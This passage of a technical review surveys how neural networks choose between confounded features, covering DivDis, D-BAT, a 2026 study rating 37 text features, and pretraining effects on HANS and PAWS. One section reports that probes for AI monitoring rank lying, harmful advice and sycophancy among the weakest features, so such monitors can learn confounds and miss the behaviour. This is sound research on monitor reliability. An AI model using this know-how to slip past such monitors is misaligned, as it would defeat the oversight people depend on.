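| Waterbirds | 50.0% | 7.0% | 26.5% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| CelebA, open mouth | 50.0% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
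| CelebA, attractive | 50.0% | 41.1% | 59.8% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI | 33.3% | 22.8% | 40.5% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

The comparison isn't quite fair, as the researchers acknowledge, because the other methods had no access to the unlabelled data and need minority examples. MultiNLI is also only partly confounded, since the presence or absence of a negation word can't distinguish three labels. Average accuracy hides some of the difference between methods. On MultiNLI, group DRO averaged 79.1% and DivDis 79.9%, although their worst-group accuracies differed by more than 30 points.

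DivDis also used 16 labels from the target data to choose its head, but two further experiments suggest that these labels don't explain its accuracy. When the researchers trained two ordinary networks independently and used the same selection stage to choose between them, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 36.0%, because neither network had learned to recognise birds well enough. The researchers also gave labelled target images to two other methods, one that added them to ordinary training and one that retrained only the last layer on them. Both did worse with 128 labels than DivDis did with four.

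The effect was smaller on a collection of chest X-rays. Many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, which a classifier can detect instead of the disease. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) from 0.717 to 0.737. The researchers had also selected the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing that drains are the problem and which images contain one.

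### Why low mix rates hurt

DivDis works best on HappyFaces when the mix rate is around 50%, because face and caption are then statistically independent in the unlabelled set, and the penalty pushes the heads towards independent predictions. At lower mix rates, a correct face classifier and a correct caption classifier are not independent, so the penalty pushes the heads away from that pair.

Suppose the mix rate is 10%, with both kinds of cross image equally common. Then 45% of the unlabelled images are happy in both respects, 45% are sad in both, and 5% fall in each cross group. If the features were independent, each group would have 25%. The mutual information between expression and caption is therefore

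$$2 \times 0.45 \log_2 \frac{0.45}{0.25} + 2 \times 0.05 \log_2 \frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

The same calculation for other mix rates gives:

| Mix rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information (bits) | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

When cross images make up 10% of the unlabelled set, two perfect classifiers incur a penalty of 0.53 bits, and the heads can lower it only by making mistakes. Two independent heads that each answer "happy" half the time must disagree on half the images. To be independent, the heads would therefore have to disagree on another 40% of the set, where face and caption match and one of the heads must be wrong about both. The labelled examples discourage this, since those images look just like the training images. But a large network can fit its training images and still classify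 similar new images differently.

Having few cross images is a separate difficulty. At a mix rate of 0%, the unlabelled set has no cross images, so it adds no information that the labelled set lacked. At 10%, the score of 0.925 shows that the unlabelled set does contain this information, but a method has to look for features that disagree only occasionally.

Another method, D-BAT, asks for even more disagreement than DivDis. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train a first network in the ordinary way, then a second one that must fit the same labels while contradicting the first on unlabelled images. For two classes, with $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the probabilities that the two networks give to class 1, the penalty on each unlabelled image is

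$$-\log\big(p_1(1 - p_2) + (1 - p_1)p_2\big).$$

It is zero if the networks confidently give opposite answers and grows without limit if they confidently agree. This suits a mix rate near 100%, where the spurious feature is almost always wrong.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, compared the two penalties on a simple problem in which straight lines classify points in a square and the first line found is the spurious one. They proved that D-BAT finds the correct second line when the mix rate is 100%, while a version of DivDis that trains one head at a time finds a diagonal that blends the two features. At 50%, DivDis finds the correct line, while D-BAT reverses the spurious line and so gets the training labels wrong. On images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, both methods lost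 up to 30 points of accuracy when the mix rate differed from the one that suited them best, and adjusting the penalty's weight did not make up for the loss.

This makes D-BAT's results on coloured digits easier to interpret. In a version of Colored MNIST where each of the ten digits always had its own colour in training, ordinary training reached 12.3% accuracy on randomly coloured test digits and D-BAT reached 90.2%. The unlabelled digits were also randomly coloured, so with ten colours, the colour pointed to the wrong digit about nine times in ten, and the mix rate was close to D-BAT's ideal. The researchers kept whichever of the two networks did better on validation images, which works only if those images include counterexamples.

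A user who doesn't know the mix rate can't tell which penalty to use. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) presents ACE, a method that needs only a lower bound on how often two features disagree in the target data. This is a much weaker assumption than knowing the mix rate, though someone still has to supply the bound.

### How many features there are

HappyFaces requires two classifiers because a person decided that faces and captions were the features that mattered. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of an image with one handwritten zero above another, or a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could also use the upper left curve of either zero, or hundreds of other fragments. Unlabelled images with a zero above a one separate the top digit from the bottom digit. Unlabelled images of digits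 whose left and right halves come from different numbers separate the halves. The choice of unlabelled images therefore determines which alternatives a method can discover.

Finding more than two features is also harder. Lee and colleagues built each image from four small pictures, any one of which predicted the label perfectly in training, and gave DivDis four heads. The best head for each picture scored 99.4% on handwritten digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on the photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. DivDis would probably have missed a core feature as hard to learn as the photographs.

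Adding heads doesn't reliably solve this. A flexible network can fit the labelled images and give any answers on the rest, so two heads can differ without either using a sensible feature. Benoit and colleagues proved that for $n$ unlabelled images there can be $2n - 1$ classifiers that are each at most 50% accurate, with every pair disagreeing on at least half the images. In their experiments on confounded Waterbirds, increasing the number of heads from two to five barely changed the worst-group accuracy of a weaker encoder, which stayed at about 50% for DivDis and 57% for D-BAT. Changing the network or its pretraining had a much larger effect, with gaps of 10 to 20 points between the best choice and the second best.

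Unlabelled images do not remove the need for a helpful inductive bias, and how well they work depends on that bias. Benoit and colleagues built two unlabelled sets for D-BAT and kept the labelled data the same. On one set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% and a convolutional network 56.7%. On the other, the simple network fell to 55.4% and the convolutional one rose to 77.0%. D-BAT worked when the unlabelled images contradicted the feature that the first network had learned, and that feature depended on the type of network.

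### Tanks in the forest

In an old and probably untrue story, the Pentagon trained a network to find tanks among trees, but it learned to distinguish the weather instead. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated this in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, using photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image encoder pretrained on pictures paired with text. It separated the training images perfectly but made errors on unlabelled images in which the link between tanks and brightness was weaker.

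Their algorithm then produced a second classifier from the unlabelled images. The researchers looked at the images on which the two classifiers disagreed most, and the two most extreme ones were enough to tell that the new classifier was detecting tanks. A person can therefore choose between the classifiers by looking at just two pictures. But the post offers thin evidence for the method. It shows rows of 30 example images and reports no accuracy figures, and a reader who asked how the algorithm worked was told that the details would follow in a paper. CLIP had also been trained on a huge number of captioned pictures before the experiment, so it may already have represented tanks well, and the post doesn't compare it with an encoder that lacked this training.

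### Clustering or generalisation

One reader of the HappyFaces announcement objected that the task is a clustering problem. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four clusters and use the labelled set to identify the smiling HAPPY cluster and the unsmiling SAD one. It could then build one classifier by grouping each of the remaining two clusters with one of these, and a second by swapping the remaining two. The reader thought this method showed what kind of problem the task was, but didn't expect it to win because the clustering step ignores the information in the labels.

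The objection is largely right about HappyFaces. The validation images come from the same four combinations as the unlabelled ones, so algorithms are not tested on new combinations. But the labels contribute more than the objection implies. Photographs of faces could also cluster by age, lighting or pose, and the labels narrow the search to features that predict them. At a mix rate of 10%, each cross group makes up only 5% of the images, so a general clustering method could easily miss it.

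A better test of the objection is to use unlabelled images of different things from the test images. Pagliardini and colleagues trained and tested on the digits 0 to 4, with randomly coloured digits from 5 to 9 as the unlabelled set. D-BAT still reached 90.1% accuracy, against 27.1% for ordinary training. Clusters of sevens and eights would not directly classify a two, so the second network must have learned something more general about shape. The result was much weaker with harder images. On the joined pictures of digits and vehicles, accuracy was 73.3% with unlabelled cars and trucks but 58.0% with other photographs, such as frogs and cats, where guessing gives 50%. Some of what these methods learn generalises, but they work much better when the unlabelled images include the combinations on which they will be tested.

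### When one group has no labels

Statisticians have approached a milder version of the problem with explicit assumptions. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) removes one of the four Waterbirds groups, waterbirds on water, from the labelled data but keeps it in the unlabelled target data. The other three groups have labels, so the labelled data include plenty of birds on the "wrong" background. The method is also given the background of every target image.

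Among the target images with water backgrounds, some show landbirds, for which labelled examples exist, and the rest must be waterbirds. Let $p_L(x)$ be how common an image like $x$ is among labelled landbirds on water, $p_T(x)$ how common it is among all target images on water, and $w$ the share of waterbirds among the latter. Then

$$P(\text{waterbird} \mid x, \text{water}) = 1 - (1 - w)\frac{p_L(x)}{p_T(x)}.$$

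An image that is common in the target data but rare among known landbirds is probably a waterbird. A classifier trained to distinguish labelled images from target images can estimate the ratio of these two frequencies without modelling the images themselves.

This relies on two assumptions. Landbirds on water must look the same in both datasets, because otherwise an unfamiliar camera could make a landbird look like a waterbird. Some kinds of image must also occur for landbirds on water but never for waterbirds on water. Among those images, $w$ only dilutes the landbirds, so the ratio gives its value.

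In 50 repetitions of each experimental setting, the method usually beat two simpler ones that ignored the missing group. It could do worse than them when either of the groups on land became very small, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the data having, in effect, more than one missing group. Fully confounded data have two missing groups, so each background would come with labelled birds of only one kind. The subtraction would then have to work separately on land and on water, and its assumptions would have to hold in both places. The known backgrounds would still show which feature to ignore, because someone had to choose the background as the property to record.

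## Thirty-seven text features and which one a model learns

With fully confounded data and no outside information, the training procedure's inductive bias decides which feature a classifier uses. A 2026 study measured this bias for 37 properties of text and found that a single number for each property could predict most outcomes. A human designed the experiments and wrote up the results, while AI agents mostly ran the experiments, using an automated research scaffold developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

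### Spanish code and English prose

Suppose someone wants a classifier that separates passages containing code from ordinary prose, but in the training set all the code comes with Spanish text and all the prose is in English.

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Contains code | training, label X | test |
| Prose only | test | training, label Y |

Language and code predict the label equally well in training but predict opposite labels in both test cells. A classifier that learned to recognise code will label English code X and Spanish prose Y, while one that learned to recognise Spanish will do the reverse. A language model fine-tuned on the two training cells classified the test passages by language.

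They repeated this with other binary features, such as formal or casual style, confident or hedged claims, true or false statements, and whether the passage contained the planted word "walnut". Thirty-seven features make 666 pairs, and 663 could fill all four cells. The researchers trained on each pair twice, once on each diagonal of the grid (the other diagonal in the example above would be Spanish prose against English code), which gave 1,326 contests. One language model wrote most of the passages, and another checked that each had the intended properties. Both classes used the same pool of topics, so a passage's subject did not predict its label.

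Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with public weights. In fine-tuning, the researchers trained the whole model to answer X or Y when given a passage. They also trained probes, which are linear classifiers that take the model's activations as input (the numbers it computes internally for each token, or fragment of text). Training a probe leaves the model unchanged, so the probe is a new head on a fixed encoder. The main probe averaged the activations over all the tokens in the passage.

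### One rating per feature

For two features A and B, let $D_{AB}$ be the log-odds that the classifier gives to A's answer over B's, averaged over the two test cells. The unit is the nat. Zero means even odds, and each additional nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so five nats correspond to odds of roughly 150 to 1. The researchers looked for a strength $s$ for each feature such that

$$D_{AB} \approx s_A - s_B.$$

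The strengths work much like chess ratings. If language beats code by six nats and code beats formality by four, language should beat formality by ten. Features might not have behaved this way, since code could have lost to language and still beaten a feature that language lost to. To test the strengths, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the other pairs and predicted the missing result.

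| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Fit on held-out pairs (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Held-out winners predicted correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Trios where A beats B, B beats C and A beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Probes and fine-tuning each have their own ratings, and the rank correlation between the two sets was only 0.63. Within each method, the ratings carried over well to four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning, so they seem to reflect something these models share rather than a quirk of one small model. The ratings worked less well in a test with six correlated features instead of two, where probes and fine-tuning also agreed less.

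Some of the strongest features, such as language and "leetspeak" (replacing letters with digits), affected the whole passage. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim) and references to being an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for classifiers that monitor AI systems. If every sycophantic reply in the training data answers a user seeking validation, the classifier may learn to detect such users and miss sycophancy towards everyone else.

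Making false claims more blatant barely helped the probe. In one pair, the training data set emotional wording against false claims. A test passage in flat language consisted entirely of false claims, including that clockwork engines under the Atlantic drive the tides, but the probe still classified it by its tone. Across the pairs, intensifying the losing feature moved the probe towards it by 0.22 nats on average and reversed one contest out of 663. The same change moved the fine-tuned model by 3.7 nats, enough to reverse 58% of near-ties but not the decisive contests. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, harmful advice most of all, though they mostly remained near the bottom of the ranking.

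The researchers rated the project as slightly less rigorous than an interim update from a research training programme. They thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but put the chance that the overall story was right at about 80%. They had spot-checked the code's headline results without reviewing the code in detail. They worried most about the process that generated the passages, which they had also only spot-checked. Flaws in that process could affect every contest a feature took part in, which would change the feature's rating without making the ratings fit the results any worse. The broad ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the exact figures, especially as passage length, topic and paragraph layout predicted the winners no better than chance, or barely better.

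### Why a probe follows the longer vector

The probe results have a fairly simple explanation. Suppose that each feature shifts a passage's average activation by a fixed vector. Let $u$ be the shift from English to Spanish, $v$ the shift from prose to code, and $m$ the midpoint. The cell averages are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Spanish code:} &\quad m + \tfrac12 u + \tfrac12 v \\
\text{English prose:} &\quad m - \tfrac12 u - \tfrac12 v \\
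\text{Spanish prose:} &\quad m + \tfrac12 u - \tfrac12 v \\
\text{English code:} &\quad m - \tfrac12 u + \tfrac12 v.
\end{aligned}$$

The researchers' probe carried a strong penalty on large weights. A probe of this kind scores a passage approximately along the line that joins the two training averages, which points in the direction $u + v$. Measured from the midpoint, its score for Spanish prose is

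$$\left(\tfrac12 u - \tfrac12 v\right) \cdot (u + v) = \tfrac12\left(\|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2\right).$$

The terms containing $u \cdot v$ cancel, so the score is a difference between two numbers that each depend on only one feature, which is why a rating system fits so well. If $u$ is longer than $v$, the score is positive and Spanish prose gets the label of Spanish code. English code gets the same score with the opposite sign, so the model labels both test cells by language. Training on the other diagonal changes the direction to $u - v$ but gives the same margin.

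The probe still uses the weaker feature. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, with lengths of three and two, the score is 6.5 for Spanish code, where the features agree, and 2.5 for Spanish prose, where they conflict. The code feature can therefore lower the score but can't change its sign.

When the researchers measured how far each feature moved the average activation, the distances predicted the probe ratings well, even for unusual features such as text in capitals or a planted random string. The predictions were approximate, partly because real features don't add up exactly as the derivation assumes. If the derivation is roughly right, an encoder can change what a probe learns by changing the relative lengths of the code and language vectors. With a long enough code vector, the probe would follow code even if a weak trace of language remained.

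The length of a feature's vector has to be measured relative to how much the activations vary in that direction. This explains an apparent conflict with *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), which found that amplifying one of two features in artificial data barely affected linear models. Amplification lengthened the feature's vector but increased its noise by the same factor, so the relative length stayed the same. The features were also imperfect predictors of the label. However, networks with just one nonlinear hidden layer relied too heavily on the amplified feature, and adding depth made this worse. An image network also relied too heavily on the larger of two coloured shapes, even when the smaller one predicted the label better.

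### Why fine-tuning differs

The derivation treats $u$ and $v$ as fixed, but fine-tuning changes the network that produces them. A feature that starts with a short vector can end up with a long one if small weight changes are enough to strengthen the feature.

The planted words and phrases show this most clearly. One "walnut" in a long passage hardly moves the average activation, so it is a weak feature for a probe that reads the average. A fine-tuned model can learn to attend to that one token and carry the information to the answering position. The researchers suspected that this explained much of the difference between the methods but could not confirm it. Their supporting evidence was that a feature's fine-tuning strength had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the size of its shift at the answering position, compared with 0.63 for its shift averaged over the passage.

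Fine-tuning also produced results that no single rating can represent. When confident, happy passages had one label and hedged, sad ones the other, the model learned mood. When confident, sad passages had one label and hedged, happy ones the other, it learned confidence. The researchers found such reversals almost only in fine-tuning, as the derivation would suggest, but could not determine what caused them. Results were also unstable when two features were nearly tied. In about 40% of these training runs, the model gave nearly every passage the same label and used neither feature. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

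### Why easier features tend to win

Earlier work on images found similar preferences and traced them to how easily a network can extract each feature. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on pictures in which two properties, such as shape and colour, predicted the label perfectly. They then trained linear decoders to recover each property from the networks' activations. Colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture. Untrained networks showed the same order. Training sometimes made the less preferred feature harder to recover than it was in the untrained network, so pretraining on confounded data could damage a feature that a later task needs.

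A network can favor an easy feature over a more reliable hard one. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen used strings of 32 binary digits. A linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first half, but extracting the hard feature from the second half required a nonlinear calculation. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, yet the network favored the easy one even when it matched only 80% of the time.

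*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) reported a more extreme result with "dominoes", images that stack a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. Every 0 was paired with a car and every 1 with a truck. A network trained on the photographs alone distinguished the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy, but four kinds of network trained on the dominoes made no use of the photographs. Swapping the photographs at random had no effect on the networks' outputs, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the test with ten digits and ten kinds of photograph. On test images that broke the pairing, the network's answer matched the digit about 99% of the time.

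Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify perfectly using that feature. A feature whose classes can be separated by one straight cut is simpler than one whose classes alternate in five or seven bands. In artificial data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive, networks used only the simple one. They did the same in another dataset where the simple feature was only 95% accurate and the complex ones were perfect. In the probe derivation, by contrast, the losing feature still affects the score.

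Networks learn spurious features even when the core feature is just as simple, so simplicity is not the whole explanation. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied linear classifiers on tasks where the core features predict the label perfectly. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, they identified two causes of this reliance on spurious features, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

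Geometric skew comes from the size of the weights that a classifier needs. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest set of weights that separates all the training examples by a fixed margin using core features alone, and let $w_{\text{min}}$ be the smallest set that does so for the counterexamples alone. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more examples takes larger weights, probably because a larger set includes more difficult ones. It is therefore cheaper to classify most examples by the spurious feature and use core features only for the few counterexamples. For a classifier with the widest possible margin and a spurious feature with values of $\pm 1$, they proved that the weight on that feature is at least

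$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\|w_{\text{min}}\|}{\|w_{\text{all}}\|}}.$$

If the ratio is 0.01, the weight is at least 0.8. As counterexamples become rarer, the ratio approaches zero and this lower bound approaches one. Reversing the spurious feature then shifts the score by about two, which is enough to misclassify an example one unit from the boundary.

Statistical skew comes from training for a limited time. Suppose there are four kinds of example, each a combination of a core value and a spurious value, and the core value always matches the label. The boundary with the widest margin ignores the spurious feature, however rare the counterexamples are. But early in training, gradient descent increases the spurious weight in proportion to $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the fraction of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. The loss and its gradients then become small, so later steps correct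 this only slowly. The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

To test for statistical skew separately, Nagarajan and colleagues took data balanced between the two groups and duplicated the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Duplicates don't affect which weights can separate the data, so they add no geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the spurious feature.

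Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) also analysed linear networks in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They showed that features shared by large clusters of examples are learned faster and still have more influence after training. They found that this can persist even when training discourages wide margins, so margins are not the only cause.

These accounts mostly concern data with some counterexamples. With none, $w_{\text{min}}$ is zero, $p$ is one, and no example lowers the spurious weight. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) suggests that large networks tend to learn whichever rule leaves fewer examples to memorise, but on fully confounded data neither rule leaves any. The outcome then depends on how easily the network can extract each feature, which the strength ratings seem to measure.

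### Naming the intended feature

A developer who wants a model to learn the weaker feature can describe that feature in the prompt. In the text study, a prompt might tell the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain and to ignore everything else. The researchers compared fine-tuning with such prompts to fine-tuning with a neutral prompt. Naming a feature moved the model towards it in the large majority of the 1,326 combinations of pair and named feature, including most of those where that feature had been losing. Naming some of the strongest features moved the model away from them, as they had little room to improve. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming also worked well for lying and the other safety-related features.

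The instruction barely changed the probe results, even though it came before the passage and could have affected how the model processed it. It changed the model's answer but hardly changed the model's representation of the passage, so the two vectors kept roughly the same lengths.

An earlier study, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023), tested the same idea without any training by giving GPT-3 models 16 examples in the prompt. In one case, the examples were positive film reviews with one label and negative restaurant reviews with the other. The models then labelled texts whose sentiment and topic pointed to different labels. The researchers tried to steer the models towards the less standard of the two features, such as topic or length, and the table shows how often the answers followed it, averaged over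 several tasks.

| | Original GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| With an instruction naming the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| With label words that name the feature's values | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| With an explanation after each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| With examples that separate the features | 65.5% | 51.6% |

An instruction helped only the model that had been instruction-tuned, or trained to follow requests. For that model, naming the feature helped slightly more than adding examples that separated the features. But strong preferences were hard to overcome. The model kept classifying reviews by sentiment when an instruction pointed to punctuation, and also in a separate test where the examples pointed to punctuation. Naming a feature supplies the information that confounded data lack, but the model must still connect the description to the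 right feature and give that feature enough weight.

### Adding counterexamples

The text study also included counterexamples from both empty cells, labelled by the weaker feature. For both probes and fine-tuning, the effect depended on the number of counterexamples, not their fraction of the training set. Twenty counterexamples among 2,000 passages should therefore help about as much as 20 among 200.

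This is hard to explain by statistical skew, which depends on the fraction. It fits better with *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), which treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. A simple rule takes few bits to state, but each exception to it lengthens the description. With enough exceptions, a more complex rule that has none gives a shorter description overall. Examples that fit both rules add almost nothing to either description, so adding more of them makes little difference. Fully confounded data contain no exceptions to the simple rule, so more data of the same kind will not make the complex rule's description the shorter one.

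The researchers also tried filling one of the empty cells. In the opening example, this would mean adding English code with the label X and testing on Spanish prose. The rule "X if the passage contains code" fits all three training cells, but so does "X if the passage contains code or is in Spanish", which gets Spanish prose wrong. The third cell therefore weakens the confounding but doesn't remove it.

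Adding the third cell moved nearly every pair towards the intended feature, by 10 to 20 nats, and the classifier got the fourth cell right in 69% of cases. The classifier failed consistently when the original gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats, or odds of roughly 330,000 to 1. Most of the failures involved safety-related features such as lying. The third cell hardly helped when the competing feature was a change to the whole text, such as leetspeak.

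## Sentence pairs and what general pretraining contributes

The text study added its counterexamples on purpose, but large datasets often contain a few by accident. A model that has already learned a lot about language might need only those few, or none. General pretraining teaches a model to predict missing or upcoming words in a huge collection of text and doesn't target any particular spurious feature, but early pretrained language models still did much better than models without pretraining on some tests designed to detect reliance on shortcuts.

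### The word-overlap shortcut

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on MultiNLI, an inference task in which the first sentence of each pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The hypothesis usually follows if all its words also appear in the premise. But "the lawyer followed the judge" does not imply "the judge followed the lawyer". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test called HANS from 30,000 pairs with complete word overlap. The hypothesis follows in half of them, so a model that relies on overlap scores 50%.

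*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) trained several models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. BERT and RoBERTa share a design, but RoBERTa was pretrained on ten times as much text.

| | Pretraining text | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, from scratch | none | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
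| BERT large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

Longer fine-tuning also improved accuracy on HANS, where BERT base had scored only 53.8% in earlier work. The model's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. Stopping when MultiNLI validation accuracy levelled off would have missed most of the gain.

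### Removing the counterexamples

MultiNLI's 393,000 training pairs include 727 in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the hypothesis does not follow. To test whether the pretrained models had learned from such pairs, Tu and colleagues removed pairs without entailment from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. As a control, they removed the same number of pairs at random.

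Randomly removing training pairs did not change accuracy on HANS, but removing high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model. Once the removed high-overlap pairs amounted to 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, no better than models without pretraining. RoBERTa large did slightly better. Pretraining had made the models better at learning from rare counterexamples, but they still needed some in the training data.

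The 727 pairs are probably only part of the explanation. Removing 6.4% of the data removes about 25,000 pairs, most of which had only partial overlap. Accuracy kept falling as more pairs were removed, so these partial counterexamples seem to have helped too.

### Paraphrases and related tasks

The gains were much smaller on a second test, PAWS. The models are trained to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, and training pairs that use the same words usually do. PAWS contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. BERT scored 40.6% without pretraining and 36.1% with it, and the best pretrained model scored 42.6%.

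The Quora data do contain counterexamples, 247 among 364,000 pairs, but Tu and colleagues suspected that models needed more of them to do well on PAWS. They trained models directly on 11,990 examples from each test. Accuracy on HANS, whose sentences come from a handful of templates, quickly reached 100%. Accuracy on PAWS rose slowly and reached only around 90% with the full set. PAWS sentences are also longer, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 for HANS.

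They then trained one encoder on several datasets at once, with a separate head for each. This raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9% and RoBERTa base's from 42.6% to 51.7%. On HANS it helped BERT (62.5% to 68.2%) but not RoBERTa. The extra datasets for the Quora task included MultiNLI and HANS, so the PAWS improvement could have come from counterexamples in those related tasks. To test this, they removed counterexamples from one dataset at a time and retrained BERT.

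| Removed from joint training | PAWS accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| 228 counterexamples from Quora | 38.2% |
| 228 random pairs from Quora | 44.3% |
| 727 counterexamples from MultiNLI | 44.3% |
| 727 random pairs from MultiNLI | 45.0% |

When the target task's training data had no counterexamples, joint training scored only about two points higher than training on Quora alone. Leaving out HANS lowered the score by just 0.6 points, although its pairs directly contradict the word-overlap rule. These results suggest that borrowing counterexamples from a related task may not help much. However, the encoder kept training on the Quora pairs throughout, so it could relearn the shortcut, which a frozen encoder could not.

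### Word overlap is not like ink colour

HANS also tests grammar that MultiNLI rarely contains, such as the passive voice. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) found that RoBERTa large correctly classified 56.2% of HANS pairs with high overlap and no entailment, but 93.6% of the same kind of pair in MultiNLI's validation set. For BERT base, the figures were 12.9% and 82.5%. A low score on HANS therefore overstates how much a model relies on overlap, and some of the fall in the removal experiment may be due to less training on unusual sentences.

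Word overlap, unlike ink colour, also matters to the correct answer. If the premise is that an actor paid a doctor, changing "actor" to "teacher" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap and also changes the label. Joshi and colleagues call such a feature necessary but not sufficient. When they removed information about overlap from RoBERTa's representation, accuracy on the rarer kinds of pair dropped sharply. Removing information about a planted "!!", which had no bearing on meaning, made little difference. It is sensible to make a representation invariant to the exclamation marks, but making it invariant to overlap would discard information the model needs.

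### Larger language models

These experiments are dated, as BERT large has only 340 million parameters. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had a planted flaw. The results depended on the task. In one question-answering task, the correct response to every flawed example was "no answer". Raising the share of flawed examples from 10% to 90% cut average accuracy after supervised fine-tuning from 46.5% to 10.8%, and the largest model's accuracy fell most, from 47.2% to 7.0%. But when the flaw was an irrelevant date in the correct answers, accuracy rose slightly, from 39.9% to 42.3%.

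Scale alone is therefore no guarantee, although even the 90% condition left a tenth of the examples unaffected. With no counterexamples, even the 27-billion-parameter model in the text study, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, strongly preferred some features over others.

### When pretraining changes the preference

Pretraining can sometimes determine which of two perfectly correlated features a model uses, even without counterexamples. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) generated sentences in which a grammatical feature always agreed with a superficial one. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had its main verb in the "-ing" form and contained the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 had neither. Pairing four grammatical features with five superficial ones gave 20 tasks. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million to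 1 billion words and compared them with the published RoBERTa base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion.

Only the published model regularly favoured grammatical features, and it still relied on the superficial feature much of the time. It usually did not rely on "the", even though the word predicted the label perfectly, but all the models strongly favoured title case. Most of the smaller models could already recognise the grammatical features when no superficial feature competed with them, so the additional pretraining text mainly changed which feature a model favoured.

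It also reduced the number of counterexamples needed, as the researchers found by replacing up to 1% of the 10,000 training sentences.

| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples at which grammar began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | no full switch even with 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | partway there with none |

This is consistent with the swap argument. A preference for grammar is useful if the label is meant to track grammar, but someone who wanted to detect the word "the" would have been worse off with the published model. The extra information came from the pretraining text, where grammar helps predict words, and from the assumption that the new task depends on similar features.

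### How easily a model can extract each feature

Why does pretraining overcome the word "the" but not title case? Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that the answer depends on extractability, or how easily a classifier can learn to detect each feature starting from the pretrained model. They measured it by description length. Suppose a sender must transmit a feature's labels to a receiver who already has the sentences. The first block of $n_1$ yes-or-no labels costs one bit each. Both sides then train a classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on. The total cost is

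$$\mathrm{MDL} = n_1 - \sum_{i \geq 1} \log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1),$$

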